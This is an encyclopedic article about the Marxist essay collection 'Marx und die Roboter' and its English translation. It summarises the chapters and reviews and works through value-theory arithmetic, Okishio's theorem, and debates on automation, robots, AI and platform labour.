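# Marx und die Roboter (Marx and the Robots), a Marxist essay collection on automation, AI and labour

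## The book, its contributors and its reception

*Marx und die Roboter* ("Marx and the Robots") is a German collection of essays on what robots, artificial intelligence and digital networks do to human work. Florian Butollo, a researcher on work and globalisation, and Sabine Nuss, a political scientist, edited it for the Berlin publisher Karl Dietz, which published it in July 2019. Pluto Press, a radical publisher in London, published an English translation in February 2022. The contributors start from Karl Marx's theory. According to the publisher's announcement of the German edition, they share the question of how an analysis in Marx's spirit can explain technological change today. The announcement also raises the questions of how much of the change is new, how much is something old in another form, and whether critics of capitalism need new concepts at all.

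Most of the contributors argue against two predictions that were popular at the time. One is that machines will soon make workers superfluous. Elaine Graham-Leigh, who reviewed the English edition for the British socialist website Counterfire, notes that Judy Wajcman's opening essay disputes many books that make this prediction. The other is that digital technology will bring about a society beyond capitalism. Christopher Wimmer (2019), in *Karl Marx und die Roboter*, a review for the Berlin weekly Jungle World, names the British journalist Paul Mason as its prominent advocate. Mason argued in *Postcapitalism* (2015) that information costs almost nothing to copy and so undermines prices and private property. "Fully automated luxury communism", a slogan that the British writer Aaron Bastani used as a book title in 2019, refers to a more ambitious vision in which machines do the work and everybody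 shares the abundance.

The pessimists and the optimists share technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Wimmer reports that the contributors think this view makes a fetish of technology, whether it comes from the left or the right. Their own account starts with the firm, which automates where automation is profitable and otherwise leaves people to do the dirty work. On this reading, digitalisation looks less like an upheaval than "a hesitant search process", a phrase Wimmer quotes from the book.

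### Editors and contributors

According to Pluto's page for Butollo and Nuss's *Marx and the Robots*, Butollo is a research fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society in Berlin, and Nuss is managing director of the Karl Dietz Verlag and has written books on Marx, economic crises and digitalisation. In the year the German edition appeared, Butollo (2019) pointed out in *Brüche und Kontinuität* ("Breaks and Continuity"), an article for a social work journal, that an Amazon warehouse worker and somebody with an IT job live in considerably different realities. If that is right, a single verdict on "digital work" would be of little use, which helps to explain why the collection goes case by case.

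*Marx und die Roboter* has twenty authors, including its editors, Butollo and Nuss. It opens with the editors' introduction and an essay by Wajcman, and the other 16 chapters are in four parts.

The first part covers history and theory. The philosopher Elena Louisa Lange uses Marx to interpret the digital revolution. Dorothea Schmidt, an economic historian, fact-checks what Marx wrote about the industrial revolution, and the historian Karsten Uhl traces the dream of the "factory without people" through the twentieth century. Frigga Haug, a Marxist-feminist sociologist, looks back on "Automation and Qualification", the West German research project on automated work that she led from the 1970s. The sociologist Christian Meyer closes the part with a survey of materialist debates about technology.

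Part two has only three chapters, on machines in particular settings. Kim Moody, an American writer and trade unionist, covers robots in manufacturing. Sabine Pfeiffer, a sociologist of work, writes about the slow start of lightweight robots, small robot arms built to work beside people without a safety cage. Franza Drechsel and Kristina Dietz write about agriculture.

In the third part, Butollo writes about global production networks, Nadine Müller about software and democracy at work, and the political economist Phoebe Moore about "agile" work and the measurement of workers' feelings. The last part is about platforms. Christine Gerber examines crowdwork, in which a platform hands out paid online tasks to many scattered workers. Felix Gnisa asks whether platforms are the machine system of this century. Sebastian Sevignani writes about prosumption, in which consumers do part of the producing,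 and Timo Daum writes about artificial intelligence. The final chapter, by Simon Schaupp and Georg Jochum, discusses the possibility of democratic economic planning.

Sociologists of work set the book's tone. Dreyer, Ottaiano and colleagues (2024), in *Splitter einer Zwischenevaluation*, a review essay on recent German research into digital work, cite both Butollo and Pfeiffer among the critical writers on "Industrie 4.0", the German label for the networked factory. (Two of the four reviewers work at Butollo's institute.) A Marxist frame is one way to try to address their complaint that the field as a whole has a finely detailed picture of how firms use digital technology but has trouble fitting it into a wider political economy.

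These contributors do not deny that automation is happening. In an interview with the Luxembourg magazine forum.lu (2016), Pfeiffer said that the big carmakers had already automated practically every step on the shop floor that technology allowed. She expected considerable change in office work over the following years, citing the bank clerk who now mostly asks the questions that the IT system prescribes.

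### The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung

The book is associated with the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a foundation close to the democratic socialist party Die Linke. German Stories' *Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung* lists it among Germany's six major political foundations, which provide political education at home and abroad and are each close to a party.

The strongest ties are through the publisher, Karl Dietz Verlag. According to its *Herbst 2019 Verlagsprogramm* (2019), the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung has edited the Marx-Engels-Werke, the blue volumes from which most German readers quote Marx, since 2006. The foundation also edits the works of Rosa Luxemburg, which Dietz publishes too, and has its own book series there, *Texte* (2000).

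The foundation may have helped fund *Marx und die Roboter*, but the evidence is indirect. Dietz's programme places the book next to its "Analysen" series, and the imprint of one volume in that series, *Work-Work-Balance* (Stützle, 2020), acknowledges the foundation's financial support for that volume.

Eurozine's short author profile, *Sabine Nuss*, lists Nuss as head of political communication at the foundation and an editor of the journal PROKLA. The profile is undated, so it is not clear from it whether Nuss held the foundation post while editing the book. In autumn 2019 Martin Beck was head of the publishing house and Gerd-Rüdiger Stephan was its co-managing director. Nuss was managing director by the time of the English edition.

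### Old texts and new machines

Meyer asks how far it makes sense to go back to texts roughly a century and a half old to understand digitalisation, which Wimmer calls the guiding question of the volume. Wimmer adds that the question is rhetorical. Meyer and the other contributors start from the assumption that Marx's work holds insights that are still useful, and even necessary, for understanding the present. Whether that assumption is a good one depends on what the individual chapters explain with it.

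Wimmer gives his own reasons for thinking that Marx would have had something to contribute. Software needs hardware, and hardware needs mines, factories, electricity and people to maintain it. Some seven billion smartphones, containing tonnes of cobalt, copper and aluminium, came onto the market in the ten years after the first iPhone. Marx would also have asked how the technology relates to capitalism, and would probably have concluded that no app or platform by itself makes private property or markets impossible. This is a decent reply to Mason but a much weaker one to the prediction of mass unemployment, since machines can displace workers even if the economy still depends on physical production and its property relations stay intact.

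Liu (2025), in the journal tripleC, asks whether the rise of AI implies a future without work according to Marx and David Ricardo, the English economist from whom Marx learned much of his value theory. Liu revisits the question because large language models such as ChatGPT can affect jobs made up of cognitive tasks, which earlier machines could not do.

A handful of Marx's terms recur throughout the book.

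*Living labour* (lebendige Arbeit) is work that people are doing now, as opposed to the past work stored in machines and materials. A loom, for example, stores the work of the people who built it, but it is useless until somebody operates it. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), his main work, Marx illustrates this with iron that rusts and yarn that is spoiled cotton if nobody weaves or knits it.

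*Productive force* (Produktivkraft) is a society's capacity to produce. Dietz's announcement defines it too narrowly, as Marx's name for the potential of technology. In *Capital*, Marx also includes workers' skill, the state of science and the way people organise production. This wider meaning allows Müller to treat democracy at work as a productive force in its own right.

The remaining terms belong to the labour theory of value, according to which the value of goods comes from the labour time socially necessary to make them. They are easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a workshop owner spends €80 a day on materials and the wear of machines, and €20 on wages. Marx calls the €80 *constant capital*, because its value passes into the product unchanged. During the day the workers add €40 of new value, so the product is worth €120. They have replaced their wages and produced €20 on top.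 This extra €20 is *surplus value*, the value workers add beyond the value of their wages, and Marx holds it to be the source of profit. The €20 of wages is *variable capital*, because the labour it buys creates more value than it cost. With *c* for constant capital, *v* for variable capital and *s* for surplus value:

value of the product = *c* + *v* + *s* = 80 + 20 + 20 = 120

rate of profit = *s* / (*c* + *v*) = 20 / 100 = 20%

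Most economists gave up the labour theory of value in the late nineteenth century, but a reader who agrees with them can still use a good part of the book. Moody's point that managers buy robots only when doing so is profitable requires just ordinary cost accounting. Lange's argument that robots cannot create surplus value, however, depends on the labour theory.

### The English edition

The subtitle of Pluto's English edition is *Networked Production, AI and Human Labour*, whereas the German subtitle ends in "lebendige Arbeit", or living labour. The opposite of living labour is past labour, so the German phrase implies Marx's claim that a robot is the stored work of other people. "Human labour" instead contrasts people with machines, which suggests to English readers a contest between people and robots. Several contributors think this is the wrong way to look at the matter.

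The translation of *Produktivkraft* is also inconsistent. It is "productive force" in the heading of the first part but "productive power" in the titles of Pfeiffer's and Müller's chapters, and the contents page doesn't indicate that these are the same concept. Other titles lost detail. Schaupp and Jochum's "Die Steuerungswende", whose subtitle describes an inquiry into sustainable and democratic economic planning, became "Forces and Relations of Control". Pluto's contents list omits Schmidt's "fact check" and the reference in Pfeiffer's subtitle to the "difficult start" of lightweight robots. Wajcman's essay, which was outside the numbered parts in the German edition, is chapter one in the English.

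The publisher credits Jan-Peter Herrmann with the translation, while the library record for Butollo and Nuss's *Marx and the robots* (2022) also lists Nivene Raafat as a translator.

Graham-Leigh notes that Moody wrote his chapter in 2017 and 2018 and that a longer version appeared in the journal Historical Materialism in 2018. His argument about robots was therefore four or five years old when the English translation came out in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT nine months later.

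### Reception

Wimmer calls the book gripping and finds that the contributors mostly introduce Marx's concepts well, though he regrets that they do not discuss how people might wage class struggle today. He concludes that digitalisation under capitalism brings worse jobs rather than less work, and that the current debate largely repeats old ideas in new terms. He also maintains that all the contributors support the same analysis, in which capital is driven first of all by the need to produce more cheaply, but the collection is less uniform than this suggests. Graham-Leigh notes that Sevignani and Daum treat the users of online platforms as exploited labour, a position that she rejects and that is hard to reconcile with Lange's reading of Marx.

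Graham-Leigh's overall verdict is favourable too. She considers the essays important sceptical discussions of robotics and AI. Her main reservation is the book's age, which in her view "slightly lets it down". The lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 had shown how much depends on nurses, carers and delivery drivers, so the idea that AI could replace them all felt more distant to her than it might have in 2019. Her complaint about the book's age has held up better than her reason for it, because language models have since revived the question of whether AI could replace office workers, on which the lockdowns proved little either way.

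Both reviewers are socialists and criticise the book from a position close to its own. Wimmer contributed a chapter to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Digitale Revolution und Gesellschaft* (2019), a short volume on digitalisation from the same foundation, and Graham-Leigh defends the labour theory of value in her review. Neither questions that theory, which is presumably where an economist of another school would start.

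The praise on Pluto's page is a different kind of evidence, since publishers print only what helps to sell a book. Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, commends the collection for cutting through the hype. Virginia Doellgast (Cornell University) and Matt Vidal (Loughborough University) praise it for getting away from technological determinism, and Kendra Briken (University of Strathclyde) calls it "brilliant". Briken has a connection to the project, since Dreyer and colleagues cite her alongside Butollo and Pfeiffer in the critical literature on Industrie 4.0. Pluto also quotes the German journal Soziologiemagazin, which says the collection "summarises the entire breadth of the debate about Marx and digitisation". That quotation opens with "Excellent" followed by an ellipsis, so it is an excerpt and doesn't show the reviewer's full judgement.

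## Robots in factories and on farms

The collection's opening essay began as *Automation* (Wajcman, 2017), a review of four books about the future for the British Journal of Sociology. The English edition keeps the review's title and at least some of its wording. In *The Rise of the Robots*, Martin Ford warns of mass unemployment. Richard and Daniel Susskind look forward to a society that no longer needs lawyers, doctors or teachers in their present form. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee expect machines to eliminate many jobs but hope that good policy will bring better ones. John Urry's *What is the Future?* is about who has the power to decide what the future will look like, and Wajcman, a sociologist like Urry, plainly prefers that question.

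### "This time it is different"

Ford knows that people have feared technological unemployment before. Workers who lost their farm jobs found work in factories, and later the service sector grew. Ford claims that information technology breaks this pattern because it threatens highly skilled professionals as well as everyone else.

Wajcman finds little evidence for the claim. Ford mostly tells vivid stories about what machines can do, such as IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and leaves the data to economic historians. But a computer's win on a quiz show is not evidence of how many people employers will dismiss. This objection is still fair to much writing about AI, although Ford's hunch about professionals looks more plausible now that language models can write software.

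Wajcman also criticises the widely cited estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the Oxford Martin School, that 47% of US employment is at high risk of automation. Their algorithm predicts how susceptible whole occupations are, without looking at the tasks that make up individual jobs. If software can do six of a bookkeeper's ten tasks, a researcher who counts by occupation may put every bookkeeper in the high-risk group, while one who counts by task would expect the job to change and perhaps employers to need fewer bookkeepers. Wajcman cites a 2016 OECD working paper by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn as an example of this criticism, and notes that people keep repeating the figure despite it.

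Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is also a weaker prediction than its reputation suggests. They wrote that the occupations were "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but did not predict that employers would automate them. The survival of most of these jobs therefore does not refute the estimate.

Wajcman herself argues that digital technology brings "not less work but more worse jobs". Google, Amazon and Twitter depend on a huge workforce of coders, data cleaners, page raters and people who filter out pornography. Many are subcontractors recruited through sites such as Mechanical Turk and never appear on the companies' payrolls. She accepts that software may take over these jobs too, but expects capital to create new kinds of work in unexpected places.

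She is surely right that the books under review overlook these people. But her examples show only that such jobs exist, not that they outnumber the jobs technology removes, and she gives no count. She also expects new kinds of work to turn up because they have in the past, which is the kind of inference Ford rejects.

Wajcman's remarks on care for the elderly are more persuasive. Enthusiasts recommend care robots as an answer to a shortage of carers. She suggests that the shortage might disappear if society valued care work as highly as coding and paid carers as well as coders. If so, the apparent technical need for robots is partly a result of low wages.

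### Two centuries of forecasts

Uhl's chapter shows that the idea of a "factory without people" is old. In the passage Graham-Leigh quotes, the twentieth-century story of automation already swung between "the hope of liberation from monotony and the fear of human beings being replaced". Wimmer goes back further, to Andrew Ure, who in 1835 expected the automatic organisation of factory work to make skilled labour gradually superfluous. Wimmer also mentions the "office without people" that commentators discussed in the 1980s.

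A long run of failed forecasts is a good reason to be suspicious of the next one, but it doesn't prove the next one wrong, since each forecast was about different machines. Ure was also partly right, because machines destroyed particular skills, such as handloom weaving, even though total employment grew.

Marx read Ure closely and quoted him often, so Schmidt is right to check Marx's account of the factory against the historical record.

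One part of Marx's account bears directly on robots. In the chapter on machinery in *Capital*, he argues that a machine can save labour and still not be worth buying. Take the workshop from the previous section, where the workers cost €20 a day in wages and add €40 of new value. Let *M* be the daily cost of a machine that could replace them:

the machine saves labour for society if *M* < *v* + *s* = 40

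the machine saves money for the owner if *M* < *v* = 20

At €30 a day, the machine contains less labour than it replaces, but the owner would lose €10 a day by using it. Fewer machines are profitable when wages are lower. Marx gives the example of a stone-breaking machine that Americans had invented but the English did not use, because English stone-breakers earned so little.

### Moody on profit and investment

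Moody's *High Tech, Low Growth* (2018), the longer version of his chapter in the collection, applies this kind of reasoning to the United States. In his view, whether a machine could do a job matters less than whether installing it is likely to be profitable enough. An anonymous blog page, *moody 10*, reproduces long extracts from the article, including most of its figures.

Moody begins with old predictions that can now be checked. American commercial banks lost 111,700 jobs between 1990 and 2000, about a sixth of the predicted number, which Moody thinks was probably due to mergers. By mid-2017, employment had recovered to 97% of its 1990 level. In warehouses, the number of production and nonsupervisory jobs grew by 27% in the 1990s and by another 83% by mid-2017, despite the new technology.

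Moody argues that the forecasts were so far off because people like Frey and Osborne make no effort to find out whether a technology would be economical to use. Executives seemed less excited than the forecasters. In a World Economic Forum survey that Moody cites, only 9% of them named advanced robotics and autonomous transport as a main driver of change, while 44% named flexible working and the changing work environment. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Automation, robots and the end of work myth* similarly reports that only 10% of the US companies that could benefit from robots have opted for them, and that firms often look for cheaper labour instead of investing.

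The robots that do exist are unevenly spread across industries. The United States had 233,305 industrial robots in 2015, and Moody writes that half of them, 116,653, were in the car industry. His source, Brookings' *Where the robots are*, gives the share as "nearly half". Moody's figure is exactly half the total, rounded up, so he probably calculated it himself. The discrepancy doesn't affect his point that only one industry used robots extensively, more than fifty years after it first installed them.

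His description of the spread of robots as "for the most part, slow" is more doubtful. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *US industry 135000 new robots bring jobs back home*, American industry installed around 135,000 robots between 2010 and 2015. If the two counts are comparable, more than half of the country's robots were at most six years old. The federation, the robot industry's trade body, adds that car companies gained 230,000 employees over the same years. But the car industry was recovering from a severe recession, so the gain is weak evidence of how robots affect jobs.

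Moody's own comparison covers a longer period. Car and parts makers employed 945,000 people in January 2017, or 94% of the 1978 peak of 1,004,900. This is good evidence against the idea that robots leave factories with hardly any workers. It is weaker evidence that they eliminated few jobs, because we don't know how many people the industry would have employed without them. Moody says that nobody can precisely separate the effects of technology from those of reorganisation, but he still concludes that robots were not the main cause of job losses in manufacturing. That is plausible for the many industries that had hardly any robots, but I think the question remains open for car plants.

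Moody describes how firms got more out of each working day without buying machines, by speeding up the work. At NUMMI, a car plant in California that General Motors and Toyota ran together, workers had been in motion for about 45 seconds of every minute. From 1986 management raised this to 57 seconds. The extra 12 seconds add up to 96 minutes over an eight-hour shift, or 27% more work in the same hours, with no new robots. Moody concedes that most factories will not reach 57 seconds, but in a plant with a few thousand workers even a few more seconds a minute add hundreds of hours of work. Graham-Leigh adds that fear of robots can make workers put up with such demands.

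Speeding up work has a limit, however. Once workers are busy for 57 seconds of every minute, only three seconds are left to gain, and a firm that wants more has to find another method, quite possibly machines. Speeding up work can therefore explain why firms automate late, but not why they would never automate.

To measure technical change across the whole economy, Moody uses the ratio of GDP to the value of the stock of equipment, both at current prices. This ratio grew by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, 0.9% in the 1990s, 0.3% from 2000 to 2009 and 0.08% from 2010 to 2015. He reads the slowdown as a sign that companies had become reluctant to invest in new technology.

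The ratio can't support so strong a conclusion. It grows at roughly the growth rate of GDP minus that of the equipment stock. If GDP grows by 4% and equipment by 2.2%, the ratio grows by about 1.8%. If GDP still grows by 4% but equipment grows by 3.92%, the ratio grows by only about 0.08%, even though companies are investing more. Moody also points out that information-processing and industrial equipment had made up a falling share of equipment investment since the early 1990s. This is more relevant, but computers also became much cheaper over those years, so a smaller share of spending could still buy more computing power.

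He blames the slowdown on unstable growth, uneven profits and corporate debt. Large-scale automation would need "a prolonged period of stable economic growth and rising profit rates", and he saw no sign of one. Other Marxists read the same theory differently. Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, argues that runaway productivity growth widens the gap between the expansion of capital and the demand for labour. Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, thinks that robots may at last be making it possible to mechanise electronics assembly and clothing production, which have long been hard to mechanise. He doubts that these industries will become fully automatic, but thinks that they could lose many jobs very quickly and that poorer countries could lose their route into the world economy.

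More recent robot figures are mixed. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Installed in US Auto Industry Up by Double Digits* (2025) gives a preliminary total of 13,700 robots installed in American car plants in 2024, 10.7% more than the year before. The Robot Report compares this with figures from another trade body, the Association for Advancing Automation, which show robot sales to the US automotive industry falling by 15% in the same year. Part of the difference may arise because plants install robots some time after ordering them. The federation's president also said that the United States has one of the world's most automated car industries but lags behind in other key areas of manufacturing. Moody's picture of a single heavily automated industry has therefore held up fairly well, at least for the United States.

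### Lightweight robots

Moody mostly has large, expensive installations in mind. In *Productive power in concrete terms*, Pfeiffer (2022) looks at lightweight robots, which are supposed to be cheap and easy to use, and speaks to people who make them. Graham-Leigh quotes a head of development who told his team that the company had spent millions on its robot and that it had no applications: "Nobody needs it, am I right?" Another manufacturer said that the buyer was often a managing director who had seen the robot at a trade fair and whose golf partner already had one, and that whether it made economic sense was secondary.

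This is awkward for Moody's account, in which managers buy machines for profit. The two accounts are compatible if the golf story is about purchases and Moody's argument is about large-scale use, since a managing director can buy one small robot on a whim but is unlikely to buy a whole production line that way.

In *„Intelligente“ Roboter und die Humanisierung von Arbeit* ("'Intelligent' Robots and the Humanisation of Work"), Lamberth draws on the German version of Pfeiffer's chapter, among other research, to explain why the makers found so few uses for their robots. Prices start at about €10,000, and Volkswagen has put the cost of a lightweight robot at €3 to €5 an hour, a tenth of what a skilled worker costs. By Marx's rule, factories should be full of them. Lamberth's main explanation is that the robots do not fit the way companies already organise production. A robot that works within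 reach of a person has to move slowly enough not to hurt anybody, so it loses the speed that makes other robots worthwhile. The company must also pay for a safety concept, rebuilding and training. Most of the robots that firms do install therefore work near people rather than directly with them, and one at the electronics company Thales works the night shift.

Pfeiffer (2016), in *Robots, Industry 4.0 and Humans*, found another obstacle on the shop floor. From 62 interviews in five assembly plants, she concluded that assembly work involves considerable experience and informal know-how, making it less routine and harder to replace than many people assume. An estimate like Frey and Osborne's can also go wrong by counting a job as routine based on its job description.

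Fraunhofer IAO (2016), a German institute for applied research, reported that all its one-to-one interviews confirmed that the technology works. Even experienced companies, though, had begun with unrealistic expectations. The report does not really conflict with Pfeiffer's findings, because a robot can work well even where a company has no use for it.

Where companies do use such systems, the jobs may get worse. Lamberth describes two assembly workplaces studied by the labour researcher Günther Bergmann. A display shows the worker what to do next, lights or flaps indicate the right part, and a robot brings the heavy pieces. The lifting is easier, but the work no longer requires a skilled worker, and Bergmann thinks wages could fall as a result. These are only two cases, but they illustrate Wajcman's "worse jobs" better than her own examples do, because they show both effects of the same technology.

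Pfeiffer argues in a later book, *Digital Capitalism and Distributive Forces* (2022), that companies now put more and more effort into selling goods, through advertising, transport and warehousing, and forecasting. If so, weak investment in factory robots need not mean weak investment in technology. Companies may be spending the money on getting products to customers, which would also fit Moody's figures on warehouse jobs and on the rising share of transport equipment.

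### Farming

"Drones, Robots, Synthetic Foods", by Franza Drechsel and Kristina Dietz, extends the discussion to agriculture. Farming is a difficult case for anyone who doubts that machines replace people. In rich countries most people once worked on the land and only a few per cent do now, and machinery is a large part of the reason. Sceptics can fairly answer that the displaced workers found other jobs, but this took decades and depended on factories that needed them.

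Marx's rule also helps to explain why some farm work is still done by hand. Where seasonal workers pick fruit for low wages, a grower gains from buying a picking robot only if it is very cheap. A company that makes synthetic food in a factory, however, could do without both the field and the people who work in it.

### Software for rent

Moody's argument has a gap that was easy to miss in 2018. He explains why companies hesitate to buy expensive machines, but they can rent an AI model by the month, without borrowing or waiting for a decade of stable growth, and cancel if the results disappoint. This makes *M* very small in Marx's inequality. The rule that kept the stone-breaking machine out of England now favours automation wherever software can do the work well enough. So even if Moody is right that only profit gets machines into workplaces, the process may not be "bumpy and slow".

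Pfeiffer's example of robots offers the best reply. They were also cheap, but companies made little use of them because the purchase price was only a small part of the cost. A firm that rents AI also has to reorganise work around it, check its output and pay for its mistakes. These costs belong in *M* along with the subscription. Moody's barrier also still applies to data centres, because the companies that build them eventually need to make a profit and may have to raise prices if they don't.

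This reply is much stronger for an assembly line than for work done entirely on a screen. A robot arm needs floor space, safety approval and a part to pick up, and it has to slow down near people. Software that drafts letters needs none of this, and an employee can start using it before management has a plan. The banks Moody describes offer some reassurance about offices, since they computerised for decades and ended up with almost as many employees as before. But a language model can also answer customers, which goes beyond the transaction processing that bank software did in the 1990s.

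## Whether AI and platform users create value

Butollo and Nuss open their introduction with a scene from *R.U.R.* (1920), the Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot". The manager of a robot factory explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, with the fewest needs. They also quote the American journalist Kevin Drum, who notes that intelligent robots can work 168 hours a week and concludes that no capitalist in her right mind would go on employing people. Drum assumes that firms could dismiss everybody and still make money. Elena Louisa Lange disputes this in her chapter, "Voracious Appetite for Surplus Labour".

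### Lange on robots and profit

Wimmer reports that Lange separates the technical side of digitalisation from its social and economic side. A robot arm and a worker may do the same job, but they differ economically because "Robots neither have to reproduce themselves, nor do they work for a wage", a sentence Graham-Leigh quotes from the chapter. A wage covers what workers need to live and bring up children, but they can go on working after they have earned it, and surplus value comes from this extra time. A robot that costs €50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours passes €5 an hour on to the product and, in Marx's theory, adds nothing more. The workers who built the robot created surplus value, but its manufacturer has already collected that in the price.

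The workshop from the first section shows what follows for the whole economy. Suppose that every workshop replaces half its workers with machines, and that each remaining worker still adds twice the wage:

before: 20 / (80 + 20) = 20%

after: 10 / (90 + 10) = 10%

Total spending is still €100, but only half as many people are creating surplus value, so the rate of profit halves. Graham-Leigh concludes that capitalism cannot replace people with AI "and emerge unscathed".

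It may seem odd that any owner would take part in this. But the first firm to automate does very well. Say that each workshop makes 12 chairs a day, which sell for €10 each. One firm spends €90 on machines and materials and €10 on wages, makes 15 chairs, and cuts its price to €9 to sell the extra ones. If the others have to match that price:

the firm that automates: 15 × €9 = €135, a profit of €35, or 35%

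a firm that does not: 12 × €9 = €108, a profit of €8, or 8%

The automated firm's own workers created only €10 of surplus value. In Marx's account, the other €25 is surplus value from elsewhere in the economy, which the firm captures because its chairs take less labour to make than the average chair. Once the other firms have copied it, 15 chairs contain €90 of past labour and €20 of new value, so competition pushes the price of a chair down to €110 / 15, or €7.33. Every firm now earns a 10% profit. No firm can return to the old method, because it would take in €88 a day and lose €12.

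### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a theorem that seems to rule out this outcome. If real wages stay constant and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit cannot fall once competition has evened out profit rates across industries.

The example shows why. Let one good, say grain, stand for everything that firms and workers buy, and replace the chairs with sacks of grain at €10 each. The old method then uses 8 sacks for equipment and materials and 2 for wages. The new one uses 9 and 1:

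old method: 10 sacks in, 12 out, a profit of 2 / 10 = 20%

new method: 10 sacks in, 15 out, a profit of 5 / 10 = 50%

This calculation doesn't use prices, so a fall in price cannot hurt. Cheaper grain reduces what firms earn and their costs in the same proportion. The earlier 10% result came from selling at the new price after buying at the old one.

The rate of profit is also 50% in Marx's own categories, once firms are using the cheaper inputs. A sack is then worth €3.33, so a firm has €30 of constant capital, €3.33 of variable capital and €16.67 of surplus value. Each remaining worker gets the same amount of grain as before, but that grain takes far less labour to produce, so surplus value has risen from 100% of wages to 500%. The calculation that supported Lange assumed that this percentage stays the same.

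Marx knew that the rate of surplus value could rise, but he argued that there is a limit, because two people working twelve hours a day cannot produce as much surplus labour as 24 people working two hours each, even if the two could live on air. He was right, but this limits only the amount of surplus value. For the *rate* of profit to fall, the value of the machinery per worker must also keep growing, and automation makes machinery cheaper. In the grain example, the constant capital shrinks from €80 to €30.

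Defenders of Marx have several replies, but each needs a further premise. The simplest is that real wages do not stay constant. If the remaining workers won 5 sacks in wages instead of 1, profit would be 1 sack on an outlay of 14, or about 7%. Profits can fall this way, but because of higher wages rather than the robots.

Andrew Kliman and Alan Freeman object to the timing, because firms buy their machines before prices fall and investors want a return on the money they actually spent. On this view, the 10% is real. If the method then stays the same, the rate of profit recovers to 17% in the next round and 25% in the one after, and approaches 50%. It stays low only if new methods arrive fast enough to keep devaluing the old machines. This is at least conceivable for AI, where expensive hardware becomes outdated quickly.

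Anwar Shaikh questions Okishio's account of how firms choose production methods. A firm in a price war may pick the method with the lowest cost per unit so that it can undercut its competitors, even if that method ties up so much capital that the return is lower. Firms in Okishio's model would reject such a method. Which account fits better is partly an empirical question, and Moody's description of managers who wait for a good return is closer to Okishio's.

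### An economy without workers

In 1898, long before Okishio, the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev imagined an economy in which machines make everything, including other machines. Suppose ten robots build twelve new ones in a year and are worn out by the end of it. Their owner has made a profit of 20% without employing anybody. Each robot has no labour value, because no one has worked on it.

Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* gives the standard reply that even sophisticated robots are dead (past) labour, and that only exploited living labour generates surplus value. A Marxist can add that an economy in which nobody earns a wage is no longer capitalist, so a theory of capitalism doesn't have to cover it.

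This saves the theory but greatly limits what it can show. Dmitriev needs only a physical surplus and owners who can keep it. Lange also needs the premise that all profit is a share of the value that living labour creates. Anyone who accepts that premise will say that Dmitriev's robot owners have a surplus but no surplus value. But the owners still have two more robots than they started with, which would presumably satisfy Drum's capitalist. The labour theory may describe what is special about an economy of wage workers, but it does not show that owners need such an economy to get richer.

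A better argument for Lange's side doesn't depend on the labour theory of value. Workers are also customers, so if firms dismiss most of them, the goods have to be bought by the owners, the state, or people living on a basic income. That is a real problem for a largely automated economy, but a government could do something about it.

### Daum and Sevignani on users

If only people create value, the profits of companies like Facebook are hard to explain, because these companies employ few people for their size. In their chapters, Timo Daum and Sebastian Sevignani look to the users for an explanation.

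Daum's chapter calls AI the latest machine of digital capitalism, "for now". In an online paper for the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, *Glaskugel der künstlichen Intelligenz* ("The Crystal Ball of Artificial Intelligence", 2018), he argues that users produce raw data by using a platform, and AI turns the data into something the company can sell, much as a steelworks turns ore into steel. Netflix, for example, records the viewing habits of 250 million accounts and sorts its films and series into 2,000 categories, and its recommendations already accounted for 80% of what people watched. Daum also compares AI with the assembly line, which both made work more efficient and gave managers power over workers. He thinks capitalism is intensifying, and in his earlier book *Das Kapital sind wir* ("We Are Capital", 2017) he rejected the idea that these developments are leading beyond it.

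His account is ambiguous because he describes data as raw material but also says that users do unpaid work. The difference matters for the theory because, for Marx, work creates new value, while raw material is constant capital and adds none, even when production depends on it.

Sevignani's chapter is on digital labour and prosumption. His earlier article for the journal PROKLA, *Facetten der Debatte über das digitale Arbeiten* ("Facets of the Debate on Digital Work"; Sevignani, 2017), covered the same debate. He asks whether using social media is work, whether capital controls it, and whether users are exploited, and he thinks each question makes sense only if the previous answer is yes.

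Few users think of their platform use as work, since they do it in their free time, enjoy it and aren't paid. Sevignani answers that work need not be unpleasant or paid, as Marxist feminists have long argued about housework. In *What is Digital Labour?* (2013), he and the media theorist Christian Fuchs had earlier built a theory on the distinction between the English words *work*, for what people do in every society, and *labour*, for its alienated form under capitalism. In this theory, users work on their own experiences and information, with the platform as their tool, and produce something that others can read and respond to. Sevignani would reserve the word *work* for communication and cooperation between people, so a phone that merely reports its owner's location does not make the owner a worker.

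Sevignani finds the question of control harder. Users decide what to write, and in principle they can leave. But they depend on a network that somebody else owns, and the owner shapes what they do there, for instance by placing Like buttons across the web and advertisements among their friends' posts. Marxists call this *subsumption*, meaning that capital takes control of an activity and then reshapes how people do it. He notes, however, that users produce advertising data only as a by-product of talking to each other.

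### A telephone survey or an unpaid internship

Graham-Leigh doesn't accept that any of this is labour in Marx's sense. She argues that Facebook sells advertisers its claim to know its users. In her view, people who answer a market researcher's questions on the telephone are not working for the research company, and people who happen to have a Facebook account are doing even less. She also thinks that supermarket customers who scan their own shopping create no surplus value, though they may have good reason to complain.

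Sørensen gives the best answer in *Value and Productive Labour in the Era of Digital Technologies*. Labour creates value if it is part of a capitalist production process, whether or not anyone pays for it. An unpaid intern can do the same job as a paid employee, and it would be strange if only the employee created value. A platform produces advertising space aimed at particular people, and its users help to make it. Roesch, in *Die Datenfabrik* ("The Data Factory"), explains a similar model by Fuchs. The company buys servers and software and hires staff to produce the platform. But the platform is only a means of production for a second process, in which the users make the actual product.

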